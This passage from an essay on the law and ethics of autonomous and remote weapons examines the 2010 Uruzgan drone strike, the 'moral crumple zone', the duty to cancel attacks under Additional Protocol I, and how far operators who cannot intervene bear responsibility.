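| After 07:30 | Screeners reported 21 men, no women and two possible children | The same report, then "early teens", then one adolescent |
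| After 08:00 | A military lawyer in Kandahar saw no hostile act or intent | Apparently nothing |

The Predator's pilot added the word "possible" himself. He later told investigators that he did this whenever his crew was unsure of something the screeners had reported. His camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the camera operator estimated their age at about 12 without asking the screeners. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

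The screeners weakened their own warning as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reported that their leader, a civilian contractor, changed "children" to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13. She also told investigators that her team had thought the people could be hostile. The screeners reported no women, although women were in the vehicles. If the crew had relayed every message word for word, the commander would have had more reason to wait, but he would still have heard about 21 men and possible weapons.

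The investigators found that the drone's crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that they also said the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That is slightly too strong, since the pilot did mention possible children. The clearest omission was the screeners' 07:10 message. The crew's intelligence coordinator told them it was too soon to tell, and the pilot never passed their view on. He regarded continued suspicion as the cautious choice because it protected the troops on the ground.

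The last people to have doubts were officers at the team's headquarters in Kandahar, who did have authority. They took the lawyer's advice and arranged for Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them. They believed they had time because the vehicles were about 13 kilometres from the team. The commander did not know about the plan, and two other helicopters attacked on his order. He said he had reported beforehand that he was about to let them fire, but the investigators could not check this because their transcripts of his reports stopped at 06:50.

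After the first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, and stopped firing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. They could act on their doubt at once because they controlled the weapons. The lead screener, who learned of the attack only later, said it was not her job to second-guess commanders.

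One remedy would have been to give screeners a veto, but they sometimes misread video too and would have blocked some proper attacks. A smaller change would have been to give them a direct line to the controller, who could then have heard the 07:10 message in their own words. For the same reason, an operator whose link to a munition has failed needs some way to reach people near the target.

### The moral crumple zone

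The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

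Drivers of partly automated cars may be in this position. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that such drivers remain legally and morally responsible for the car without the information, training and control they need. They cite research in which people blamed the driver even when she had little chance of preventing the crash.

The person closest to a failure can still be at fault. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Investigators criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, but they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. She had a working brake, so she could do more than watch.

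An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot director for not aborting a missile in flight. His case comes closer to Elish's pattern, because he had only moments to act. Uruzgan fits the pattern poorly. General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The chief investigator found that the screeners had not influenced the strike for the worse.

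An investigator can guard against unfair blame by first working out whether the operator could have stopped the attack. If she had 12 seconds to abort and her command would have taken 13 to reach the weapon, she could not have prevented the deaths however attentive she was, and the people who approved the 12-second limit have more to explain than she does.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers it binding on every country as customary law.

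The vehicle on the road may be a lawful target, so the arrival of the bus does not automatically make the attack illegal. Someone has to judge whether the expected deaths on the bus are excessive. If they are excessive and the operator can stop the munition, she must stop it.

An operator cannot have a duty to cancel an attack she is unable to stop. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applied only to people with the authority and the practical ability to do so. On that reading, neither the screeners in Florida nor an operator who had lost her link to the weapon would have breached it.

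Meeting the duty then depends more on decisions made before launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but the shell lands within a minute or two. A munition that searches for an hour gives buses, ambulances and prisoners much more time to arrive. If nobody can cancel the attack, the commander needs good grounds for expecting it to remain lawful for the whole hour.

The word "apparent" could also give armies a reason not to watch the target. If nobody is watching, a change there may never become apparent, so an army might seem to escape the duty by removing the camera. That defence is weak, because the treaty separately requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets.

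The rules under discussion in Geneva do not settle how far an operator must be able to intervene. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 commentary, criticizes this omission in an April summary by the chair of the UN expert group. The summary calls for a responsible chain of command and for weapons that people can deactivate in good time. A military could meet the deactivation requirement with a switch that prevents the next attack but does not stop the one under way.

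### Complacency and criminal intent

Breaking the duty to cancel is not always a crime. For most war crimes, a prosecutor must also prove that the accused had a particular state of mind, and complacency makes that harder. Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. Its operator either approves the attack or fails to veto it. If she saw the mistake and deliberately let the attack continue, she could be guilty of a war crime. If she trusted the machine and noticed nothing, whether she is guilty depends on which state of mind the law requires.

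| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Is an operator who suspected nothing guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge, the usual rule at the International Criminal Court | She knew that the people were civilians and meant to attack them | No |
| Recklessness, which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted for attacks on civilians | She foresaw that they might be civilians and accepted the risk | No |
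| Negligence, which a country could adopt in its own law | A reasonable person in her position would have recognised the risk | Possibly |
| Strict liability, a possible reform | She took part in the unlawful attack | Yes |

At the International Criminal Court, the operator's mistake would need only to be honest, even if it was unreasonable, though judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has suggested treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. That would cover an operator who strongly suspected that the car was civilian and avoided looking so she could deny knowing. The Court had not adopted this reading when Coco wrote.

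In the case of the bus, the relevant crime is launching an attack that causes clearly excessive harm to civilians. The Court's rules require the accused to have judged for herself that the harm would be excessive. An operator who never noticed the bus made no such judgement.

The operator's innocence could also protect her commander. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, he can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his control. The prevailing view is that a weapon is not a subordinate, so its errors don't count as a subordinate's crimes. If the operator lacked criminal intent, she may have committed no crime that he could have prevented or punished. A prosecutor could still charge him over the attack he ordered, but would have to prove the commander's own intent.

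Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or strict liability for crimes involving these weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He hopes this would make operators more careful. The evidence for that is mixed, since holding airline pilots accountable in an experiment made no significant difference. Under a negligence standard, a court would have to consider the operator's time, training and workload when deciding what a reasonable person would have done. Strict liability would not allow for this, and could make the moral crumple zone part of criminal law. A negligence offence would be fairer if it also applied to people who deploy a weapon knowing that its operator cannot keep up.

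Coco would also require operators to explain why they approved an attack or let it proceed. That could work for a target someone has studied for an hour. During a 12-second dive, an operator could explain her decision only afterwards, when she might sincerely remember evidence she never saw.

### Responsibility without the power to intervene

The case for excusing an operator who could only watch is simple:

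1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could have changed it.
2. Once the munition was in flight, the operator could not change what it did.
3. She is therefore not responsible for the deaths on the bus.

The first premise needs care. Suppose an operator sees the bus, believes that her abort button works and decides not to press it because she wants the passengers dead. Unknown to her, the link has already failed. She could not have saved them, but she has plainly done something wrong. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar cases to argue that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise. The excuse is therefore better suited to an operator who wanted to stop the attack, or would have if she had noticed the bus, than to one who was content to let it happen.

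The argument also considers only the period after launch. If the operator activated the munition herself, she had a choice then, much as a drunk driver had a choice before he started the car. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have foreseen. If she knew that buses used the road and that the link often failed, she took a serious risk with the passengers' lives. If she had good reason to think the road was closed, she may have made a blameless mistake. This reply does not apply to a watcher who came on shift after the launch.

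An operator who accepts the post may bear some responsibility. If she knows she cannot stop the weapon but lets her superiors call her its supervisor, she helps them claim a safeguard that does not exist. However, soldiers do not usually choose their posts, and she may not know how long a command takes to arrive. It is reasonable to expect her to report that the button does not work once she finds out, and to pass on what she sees. The screeners in Florida did much of this. Holding them responsible for the strike itself would ignore how little power they had over it.

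The case for holding commanders responsible is the strongest, because they usually have choices that operators lack. A commander can refuse to launch where no one can intervene, shorten the weapon's search, or keep it away from roads that civilians use. He is still responsible if he assigns someone to watch. But his own knowledge may be limited if the supplier overstated the weapon's accuracy or the testers never tried it near a bus. The supplier or the testers then share the responsibility, even if no court can convict them of a war crime.
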